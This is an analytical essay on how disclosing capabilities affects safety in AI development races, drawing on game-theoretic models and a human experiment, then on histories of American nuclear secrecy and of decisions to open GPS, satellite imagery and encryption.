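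All these figures assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that relaxing this assumption can change whether public or private knowledge is safer. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from races that both sides know to be close. If luck matters more, both sides gain less from cutting corners, so they quickly become careful again. When capabilities are private, the danger comes largely from weak states that don't know how far behind they are, and their behaviour changes more slowly.

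The extra danger from public knowledge also disappears in this example if the race is perfectly decisive. The 2013 formulas then give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

Risk is lowest when states don't know even their own capabilities, or at least it is never higher than when each state knows only its own. This is of little use as a policy because a government can hardly avoid knowing how good its own developers are.

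Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that states choose less safety when more of them are racing, but they don't derive this. Their model has only two states, and the formula they attach the remark to has no term for the number of states. The claim is true of the 2013 formula *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which describes a perfectly decisive race, but that doesn't show it holds when luck plays a larger part.

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is doubtful for AI because the second-placed developer has a powerful system too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of the total, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own care and the loser is usually the weaker and more careless of the two. If the states know neither their own nor each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions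 count equally, a state that was already cutting corners chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions counted. In decisive races of this kind, the risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still low.

The kind of government may matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies would consider a disaster worse than autocracies would, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. If so, a democracy would choose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, to keep up with a rival that cuts corners. It is a guess that care over casualties in war extends to AI.

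### Pacing when a rival can hide its progress

In the 2013 model and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the other does. Real developers can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than racing. There is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but only while the more capable AI is beyond what safety research can handle. The firms are pacing when both advance at *g*.

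A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. The outcome depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster threatens firms that go beyond the safe level. (If the hazard grows as they go further, Fudenberg and Koh use a single equivalent rate.)

If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because racing together is more profitable even with the danger included. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain pacing but not permanent racing, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

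In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace forever and 0.34 if both race forever, so both prefer pacing. But a leader whose rival is committed to racing gets 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it races too, so it races, although both firms would be better off if neither did.

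A leading country might find the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh construct hard to accept, because the leader has to hold back while the follower races to catch up. Both pace only once they are level. The leader will agree to this if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting for that research, so it keeps racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But research that makes it less dangerous to exceed the safe level can have the opposite effect, because a lower hazard favours racing. This resembles the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

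So far, each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, after a lag *L*. A firm that had agreed to pace could then race for a period *L* before its rival noticed, gaining a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that the rival could never make up. The rival could respond only by racing too.

Hidden progress matters most at intermediate hazards, where pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper threshold it can survive any lag. In the example, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Joint racing also remains possible at every lag, so transparency allows pacing but doesn't guarantee it.

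Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, access to models before deployment. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), poor monitoring instead leads to a war of attrition when the danger is high. Each firm would stop if the other did, but keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

These firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also considered the harm to everyone else, as governments might. But governments might also value beating a rival more than firms do, and the model leaves that out.

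### How people behaved in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company in the game that Pham and colleagues later gave to AI models, choosing in every round between a safe step and a longer, unsafe one. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but the largest reward was a prize of 100 units for finishing ahead. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

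A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

People did not respond much to the level of risk. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, but there was almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They later added a 10% group, which played unsafe more often than the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption in the paper has the direction reversed, apparently by mistake.) Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a set of gambles, did not significantly predict their choices.

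The paper's title mentions falling behind, but the evidence linking it to unsafe play is fairly weak. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of playing unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of playing unsafe again were lower the further behind they were.

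The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the simplest analysis that included it, the odds of playing unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. But in an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, players who had just played safe had only 33% higher odds of playing unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

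The experiment somewhat supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. It is a poor test of Stafford and colleagues' theory, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it and the experiment didn't vary how hostile the players were. It also can't show the effect of disclosure, since every participant could see the opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

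### When disclosure calms a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

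The case fits the theory only up to that point. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead, so better information did not end the build-up. Building more missiles is also different from skimping on the safety of a new technology.

The models suggest that disclosing capabilities will make a race safer if it shows that the rivals are far apart, or if luck still matters so much that a small lead isn't worth cutting corners for. Disclosure will make the race more dangerous if it reveals a near tie when a small lead would be decisive. If the rivals are very hostile, disclosure may not help even when they are far apart, because a capable laggard that learns it can't win while being careful may decide to take more risks.

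Late in a race, telling two rivals that they are level could be the most dangerous thing to disclose if they have no agreement to pace AI development. Once they have agreed, though, each needs to see that the other is complying, and the agreement can collapse if hidden progress takes a long time to detect. Inspectors might partly avoid the danger of disclosure by confirming that both sides were below an agreed limit without publishing how close they were to each other.

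For the United States and China, the most important undisclosed information is about models that companies have built but not released. Disclosing what these models can do would probably show China that it is further behind than public tests suggest. If hostility is moderate, disclosure might reassure the United States without making China more reckless, but if hostility is high, it could persuade China that it has no safe way to win.

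## Did the American nuclear monopoly bring openness or secrecy?

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it kept secret most of what it knew about making them. The monopoly may not have caused the secrecy, which began before anyone had a bomb and continued after the Soviet Union tested one. The largest early release of nuclear knowledge was about reactors and came in the mid-1950s, when three countries had the bomb.

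### Physicists and the chain reaction

At the start of 1939, laboratories in several countries could study uranium fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which scientists had discovered weeks earlier. Physicists wanted to know whether each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms and so sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared the answer would lead to a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" to the same idea.

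In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart pieced together what happened next from letters and interviews. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and even Fermi agreed to hold back a paper.

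Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They also wrongly believed, from something they had read, that an American group had already announced their main finding.

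Szilard argued that the Americans could keep their results to themselves without losing out, because Joliot-Curie would have to do the same once they could read his work and he couldn't read theirs. Columbia never tested this, because its senior physicist decided after the French refusal that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too.

On 22 April the French team reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Publishing this result helped bring new governments into the field. A British physicist warned his government, German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and the paper may have helped start Soviet research as well.

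A year later American physicists began withholding fission research, as Szilard had wanted. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. The United States was still neutral and its government would not impose censorship, but an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In the spring of 1940 Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the sensitive ones privately.

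*Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a summary by the AI safety institute MIRI, describes Szilard's secrecy effort as largely ending when Joliot-Curie refused to join it. In Weart's account, some of the most valuable withholding of research came after that refusal.

The war explains why the physicists changed their minds between April 1939 and June 1940. Roughly the same countries could do fission research at both dates, so in the terms of the race models, enmity had risen while the number of competitors had stayed about the same. Ernest Lawrence, one of the physicists, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The Americans also had less to gain from publishing because scientists elsewhere had gone quiet. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's team, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World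 War II* programme that before the war the French and Fermi had practised "a kind of collaboration by publication". By 1940 the Americans would have been giving away results and receiving almost none.

### What the United States published in 1945

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, the first full history of American nuclear secrecy, traces it to these scientists. The Army took over the effort to keep the work secret when it ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government published a history of the project. Wellerstein wrote on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog in 2017 that he knew of no other secret weapon whose makers published a history of its development so soon after first using it.

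The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the history, officially titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* and usually called the Smyth Report. It covered the project's administration and a good deal of basic nuclear physics, but in the chapter on the bomb itself, Smyth told readers that security kept him from discussing many important matters. In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein examined reviewers' comments on a draft of that chapter. The reviewers wanted the weapon's design, the metallurgy and the chemistry taken out, but left the nuclear physics in. Smyth later recalled that he had meant to call the report *Atomic Bombs*, but that secrecy kept that title off the early copies.

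Publishing the physics made sense for a government that wanted to stay ahead, because physicists abroad already knew much of it or could work it out, while the engineering had taken years and a huge industrial effort. An entry apparently from the diary of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), describes publication as the lesser evil. Stimson wanted a statement that gave away nothing vital and would "try to take the stage away from the others". The report informed the public while also letting the government decide what the public would learn.

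A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars to work out the science behind the Smyth Report, and submitted a book in 1946. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly from the son of one of the physicists, security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core.

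### Secret by default

The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a new legal category, restricted data. This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The Commission could release any data it judged safe, but the data stayed secret until it did. As written, the definition applied to anyone's ideas, even those of people who had never worked for the government.

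Under the Act, sharing restricted data with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It endorsed the "free interchange of ideas" as essential to science, but let the Commission decide which ideas could be shared.

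The bill grew stricter as it went through Congress. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, it originally offered some international exchange of scientific information. Its section on information was first titled "Dissemination of Information", but soon after the public learned in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the title became "Control of Information". The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's timeline *Liminal 1946* (2013) records a revision that raised the maximum penalty for misusing restricted data to death or life imprisonment. Physics World's review of Wellerstein's book describes a "vast and unwieldy bureaucracy" that grew up between the end of the war and the Soviet test of 1949 to keep such data secret.

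The United States tightened its secrecy rules when it had a monopoly and was not at war. But it expected other countries to try to catch up, and the Truman administration hoped to use its lead as leverage over the Soviet Union, even as it proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan. A country that expects to lose its monopoly may have more to protect than one whose rival has already caught up.

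### Did the Act create the British bomb?

British and Canadian scientists had helped develop the bomb, and Britain thought the Americans had promised to go on sharing. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, military and commercial, should continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

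They soon disagreed about what this meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, records that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project and was now entitled to help with building its plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. The Act then turned this refusal into a legal ban, with no exception for wartime partners unless Congress approved a new agreement. Congress may not have realised that the Act broke wartime agreements with Britain. Brown says that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the 1944 agreement, and in 1947 officials still had to tell a congressional committee that an earlier one required British consent before the United States used the bomb.

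In January 1947, five months after the Act became law, a small group of British ministers secretly authorised work on a British bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain could not afford to "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain had begun working towards a bomb before the Act, so this is not a clear case of secrecy producing the competitor it was meant to prevent.

- In August 1945 Attlee wrote that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city", according to the History News Network.
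- That December, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium, as a chronology from the British Academy records.
- The Act followed in August 1946.

British government historians, in *What's the Context?* (2022), say the 1947 decision formalised what many people had assumed since Hiroshima. American reluctance to share helped cause Britain's decision to start its own programme, but Arneson also lists that decision among the reasons for the reluctance, because the Americans did not want plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack.

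The Act also cut off Canada, and a United Press report from July 1949, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, described both Britain and Canada as bitter about the American monopoly. But Canada never built a bomb, so being shut out was not enough on its own to make a country build one. Britain had other reasons, including fear of the Soviet Union and a wish to remain a great power.

Sharing would not have kept the number of nuclear states down either. If the Americans had handed over their plant designs, Britain would probably have had a bomb sooner. A joint programme, or a firm promise that American bombs would protect Britain, might have prevented a separate British bomb. In 1947 Britain had neither, and NATO was not founded until 1949. *What's the Context?* quotes the historian Margaret Gowing, who concluded that Britain had to make its own atomic deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having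 one. The Act probably hardened Britain's determination and meant that it worked alone, but the Act seems unlikely to have been decisive.

The break also hurt the United States. Under a 1946 arrangement the two countries split new uranium ore equally, and by 1947 Britain had more than it needed while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the United States became slightly more open with Britain in order to get more ore. It agreed to exchange information in nine areas, and from then on it consistently received most of the ore.

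### After the Soviet test

The Soviet Union's first bomb test, in August 1949, should in theory have weakened the case for secrecy. Britain pressed the United States for full collaboration, including on weapons. But in February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, and the talks went into what the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, called "a deep freezer".

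It is hard to separate the effects of the Soviet bomb and Fuchs on this tightening, because the Soviet test and Fuchs's exposure came within six months of each other. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a secret meeting at which members of Congress discussed the Soviet test and adjourned without deciding to increase security. This fits the view that Fuchs mattered more, though it is only one meeting. The rivalry also created new secrets. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, a month after Britain's first atomic test, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device nine months later.

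Brown thinks the material Fuchs passed on explains much of how the Soviet Union built an implosion bomb by 1949. Fuchs had acquired it at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory. If Brown is right, the most damaging leak came from inside the wartime project, whereas the 1946 Act kept information from Britain, an ally.

### Opening up reactor science

In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. Congress replaced the 1946 Act the following year. The new law still banned exchanges of restricted data, but CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* shows that it allowed exceptions under a separate section. That section let the United States share reactor knowledge, but not weapon designs, with countries that signed cooperation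 agreements. In August 1955, at a UN conference in Geneva, American, Soviet, British and French scientists presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret.

In November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders declined to release details about the industrial use of atomic energy because, as Hansard (1945) records, it relied largely on the same methods as military use. That was still true in 1955, so sharing the knowledge was no safer. But Britain and the Soviet Union now had reactors of their own, so American secrecy could no longer keep the knowledge from other countries for long.

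The United States later resumed sharing weapons knowledge, but only with Britain. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States suddenly felt vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in 1958. Quinlan's *Introduction* dates the change in American attitudes to when British weapons tests in the Pacific had shown that Britain was technically competent.

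The Americans knew they could gain from sharing nuclear information. A US document written after Britain's first test, which ICAAD has put online, lists British information that would help in analysing a Soviet explosion, as well as British expertise on the effects of nuclear weapons. It also mentions a Canadian design for reactor fuel that might more than double the output of an American plant. In this case, a second country's progress made the leading country more willing to share information with it. But the 1958 agreement shared secrets with one more government without making any of them public.

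### Which explanation fits?

| Period | Countries with the bomb | Reactor science | Weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1939 | None | Published | Not yet worked out |
| 1940 to mid-1945 | None | Mostly withheld | Secret |
| 1945 to 1949 | One | Basic physics published, engineering secret | Secret |
| 1949 to 1953 | Two, then three | Mostly secret | Secret |
| 1953 to 1958 | Three | Much of it published | Secret, shared with Britain from 1958 |

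Weapon design stayed secret no matter how many countries had the bomb. Reactor science opened up, but only about four years after the American monopoly ended, and a simple link between the number of nuclear countries and openness doesn't explain that delay.

Much of the secrecy under the monopoly came from wartime habit. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* describes the 1946 Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls". A country that had developed the bomb in peacetime might have been more open. But habit can't explain why Congress made the bill stricter as more time passed after the war.

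Espionage fits the timing better. The rules tightened in 1946 after the Canadian spy scandal, and talks with Britain collapsed in 1950 after Fuchs's exposure. But the spying was part of the rivalry, because the Soviet Union was spying to get a bomb. A competitor can make the leader more secretive years before it has the technology itself, so counting only the countries that already have the technology understates the effect of competition.

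Commercial interest could encourage either openness or secrecy. It made Joliot-Curie keen to publish, but in 1943 it led the Americans to have Churchill give up any claim to industrial benefits beyond what the president considered fair. By the mid-1950s it probably favoured openness, because American companies could hardly sell reactors abroad without explaining how they worked.

Competition for allies is the explanation in which the number of countries matters most clearly. Once the Soviet Union could offer reactor technology to other states, the United States had a reason to offer it first. This would explain why reactor science opened up but weapon design didn't, since sharing reactors could win allies and sharing bomb designs would mainly create more nuclear states. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit the commercial one, because the same reactor could win both a customer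 and an ally.

A later episode suggests that hostility between countries affected secrecy more than the number of nuclear powers did. From 1993 to 1997, the US Department of Energy released nuclear information that included a full list of American nuclear tests and their yields. FAS, in a review of Wellerstein's book, describes these releases as the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. More countries had nuclear weapons by then than in 1958, but the Soviet Union no longer existed.

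One case can't separate these explanations, because the number of countries with the bomb changed only twice between 1945 and 1958, and other things changed each time. The United States also never had a monopoly without a rival trying to end it, so the case provides little evidence of how a country would behave if nobody were close behind. Control of the bomb also differed from control of AI. The 1946 Act gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity, so no American company had a bomb to advertise or customers to reassure. American AI developers are private firms with products to advertise and customers to reassure, and they might publish things that a government with the same lead would keep secret.

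## When has a new national competitor made a technology more open?

Between 1992 and 2000 the United States loosened its restrictions on satellite imagery, encryption and satellite navigation, and in each case it faced foreign competitors or expected to soon. In 1999 it tightened its restrictions on commercial satellites because Congress feared that China was learning from American companies. These cases suggest that a new competitor tends to open a technology when customers can switch to the newcomer and secrecy no longer gives the leader much advantage, and tends to close it when the leader thinks the newcomer is learning from the leader. This pattern fits imagery well and satellite navigation less well.

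### The error in the GPS signal

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver works out where it is by timing signals from several satellites, so small errors in the satellites' clocks become errors in position. In March 1990 the US military began adding such errors on purpose, a practice called selective availability, to stop enemies from guiding weapons with GPS. Military receivers could remove the errors, but civilian ones were accurate only to about 100 metres, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a US government briefing paper. The military suspended the practice from September 1990 to July 1991, around the Gulf War, when many of its own troops were carrying civilian receivers.

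By the mid-1990s, the error added to GPS signals was protecting very little. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, described how users got around it with differential GPS. A ground station at an exactly known location compares the signals it receives with those it should receive, then broadcasts the correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were both building such networks to remove the error, which another US agency was adding. The study noted that both networks would be more accurate than GPS with the error switched off. Russia's GLONASS system, then nearly complete, had no added error.

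The study recommended switching selective availability off at once and jamming GPS locally in wartime instead. Civilian receivers used one frequency and military receivers could use two, so American forces could jam the civilian frequency around a battlefield and navigate by the other. The study also gave commercial reasons. Civilians were buying nine out of ten receivers, and a survey of companies suggested that the world market would grow from $2 billion to $31 billion by 2005, with more than half of it outside the United States. Foreign governments were reluctant to depend on a signal that the Pentagon could degrade at will, and the study warned that this encouraged them to consider building their own.

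Congress then pressed the Pentagon to stop degrading the GPS signal. Under a section of the *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, the Pentagon would have to stop after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan that included ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996 the White House promised in its *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) to end the degradation, known as selective availability, within ten years, with a yearly review from 2000. It also told the Pentagon to develop other ways to prevent hostile use.

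GLONASS was at its strongest when the White House made that promise. Russia then failed to replace ageing satellites, and by 2001 fewer than ten of the planned 24 were working. If the United States had mainly been worried about losing users to GLONASS, it would have had less reason to act in 2000 than in 1996.

### How much did Galileo matter?

The other possible competitor, a European satellite navigation system, did not exist yet. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed it in February 1999, at a cost of between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion. The Commission worried about relying on foreign systems for safety, about a near-monopoly charging for its service in the future, and about European companies' share of the market. It had asked the United States to share control of GPS, but the United States had refused, mainly on military grounds. Russia had offered full partnership in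 a civilian system based on GLONASS. The Commission also saw that the free GPS signal made Galileo hard to finance, because Europe would have to spend public money to compete with it.

President Clinton announced the end of selective availability on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited benefits to transport safety, science and commerce as his reasons and did not mention Galileo. In *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), the White House put the number of GPS users at over four million and expected an $8 billion market to double in three years. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), a reporter asked whether systems developed by others had helped prompt the decision. James Baker, head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, replied that other countries'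 systems were "not really a driver".

Three days earlier, Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, and his science adviser, Neal Lane, had sent him a secret memo, now held by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). They told him that a decision now might influence the Europeans, who were still considering whether to build Galileo, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported an online theory that the aim was "pulling the rug out from under those upstart Europeans". Other theories it reported involved a radio conference and Vice President Gore's election campaign.

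Galileo was probably a secondary reason for ending selective availability. Hans Binnendijk, who handled the issue at the National Security Council, called the commercial reason "by far the biggest" in an oral history, ADST's *The Un-Dithering* (2020). He said the second reason was to weaken the case for Galileo, partly because the Americans wanted Europe to spend its defence money on other things. The dates support his account. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, told reporters that in December 1998 he had ordered a plan for ending selective availability. That was two months before the European Commission proposed Galileo by name, though it had already been discussing a European system.

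Money also said that the only thing holding up the decision was whether the military could block GPS locally. A final test convinced the Pentagon that it could, shortly before the joint staff recommended the change in February 2000. Berger and Lane quoted the defence secretary's view that selective availability had "minimal military utility", but the government has kept most of his recommendation secret, so his reasons aren't fully known. On the evidence available, the United States had a commercial reason to improve the signal and could do so safely because it could jam GPS locally. Galileo may have made officials keener to do it soon.

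If the aim was to stop Galileo, it failed, because European ministers approved the project in March 2002. They had postponed a firm commitment in December 2000, but Lembke (2001), in *The Politics of Galileo*, attributes this mainly to disputes over funding, security and the system's legal structure. The Commission had pressed ahead in November 2000, calling a separate set of satellites a condition of European independence (CORDIS, *Galileo project set to continue*). In March 2002 it was still complaining of the "current monopoly" of GPS (Times Higher Education, *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*, 2002).

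The United States still controlled the signal after making it more accurate. Clinton's order required the Pentagon to keep its ability to restore selective availability. The United States did not decide to buy satellites without the feature until September 2007. *Selective Availability*, a US government web page, describes that step as making the decision of 2000 permanent.

The openness of GPS also helped to create its European competitor. Lembke argues that civilian access to GPS created a market worth entering, which gave European officials and companies a reason to develop satellite navigation.

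### Pictures from space

American civilian satellites had supplied pictures of the Earth to American and foreign users since 1972, but even in the mid-1980s each pixel in the best images from the Landsat programme covered a square 30 metres wide. The American government kept the much sharper images from its spy satellites secret. France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold 10-metre images to anyone who would pay. The Soviet Union started selling 5-metre images the following year, and by 1992 Russia was offering 2-metre ones.

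The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 made it easier for American companies to get licences to run their own imaging satellites. The government issued a licence for a 3-metre system in January 1993, but then applications piled up while officials argued about how to balance sales against security. President Clinton settled the dispute in March 1994 with a directive, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*.

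In his covering memo to Clinton, Berger explained the change more directly than any of the GPS documents do. Until then, he wrote, the government had refused to export imaging satellites and had not encouraged private companies to sell high-quality pictures. But capabilities that had been "the monopoly of a few countries" were spreading. Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency already had space industries, and he listed five more countries on their way to building imaging satellites. Fewer intelligence methods were still worth hiding, so it was harder to justify withholding exports. He also expected businesses from farms to oil companies to buy the pictures.

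Under the directive, officials were to look favourably on a licence application if competitors already sold similar pictures on the world market, or soon would. The directive named SPOT as an example. In 1999 an American company launched the first commercial satellite able to take pictures at 1-metre resolution.

The government kept control of whatever competitors couldn't yet supply. It restricted exports of sensitive parts and knowledge that only the United States had, because it did not want to help other countries become self-sufficient. It could order companies to stop taking or selling pictures in a crisis, and it required them to keep a year's record of what their satellites had photographed. Because competition had made it harder for the United States to restrict pictures alone, the directive also required the State Department to work out how to approach foreign suppliers about possible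 limits that all of them would observe.

Foreign competition doesn't explain the timing on its own, since SPOT had been selling pictures for eight years by 1994. The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed America's main adversary, brought better Russian pictures onto the market and left American defence companies looking for civilian work, which Berger also mentioned. Nobody seems to have known how much money was at stake. Berger gave Clinton a Commerce Department estimate of roughly $5 billion to $15 billion a year by the turn of the century, while the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994) gave a public estimate of just over $2 billion. The two figures may not have covered the same products.

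Later rules make the influence of foreign suppliers clearer. NOAA issued detailed licensing regulations in 2000, and the White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced the 1994 directive, but the comparison with foreign products remained. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available commercially from other countries. Officials set the limit at 2 metres and lowered it to 40 centimetres in 2020, long after foreign companies had started selling sharper pictures. In the same year NOAA adopted rules that put the lightest conditions on satellites producing pictures like those buyers could already get from abroad, so a foreign competitor's progress directly changes what an American company may sell.

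### Who ended the monopoly on encryption?

In the early 1970s government agencies, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ, dominated research on codes. The first people to challenge them were mostly American academics. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a person's public key to lock a message but only that person's private key can open it. This lets strangers communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key. Three researchers at MIT devised a practical version the following year. GCHQ mathematicians had discovered the main ideas a few years earlier, but Britain kept this secret until 1997.

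In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. The academics presented their work anyway. The NSA later persuaded some researchers to submit papers for voluntary review, but it never regained control of the field. Academics opened up this research without any new country entering the field, and the two governments that already had the knowledge gained nothing by continuing to hide it from people who had worked it out themselves.

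Controls on products lasted longer. For most of the 1990s American companies could easily export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. In 1996 the Clinton administration began allowing 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the government let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

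Campaigners for this change often pointed to foreign competition. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A determined foreign buyer could therefore get strong encryption without American help, though the count didn't measure how many buyers had switched. Most people abroad used American web browsers and operating systems, and got the weak encryption in those products unless they looked for something better.

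For the same reason, the export limits probably still helped the NSA read foreign messages, so the United States gave up something of value in 2000. It had reasons to do so apart from foreign products: few other governments would support its key recovery plan, software companies were lobbying hard, and online shopping needed better security. In May 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled that export limits on encryption source code violated free speech, although it later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case.

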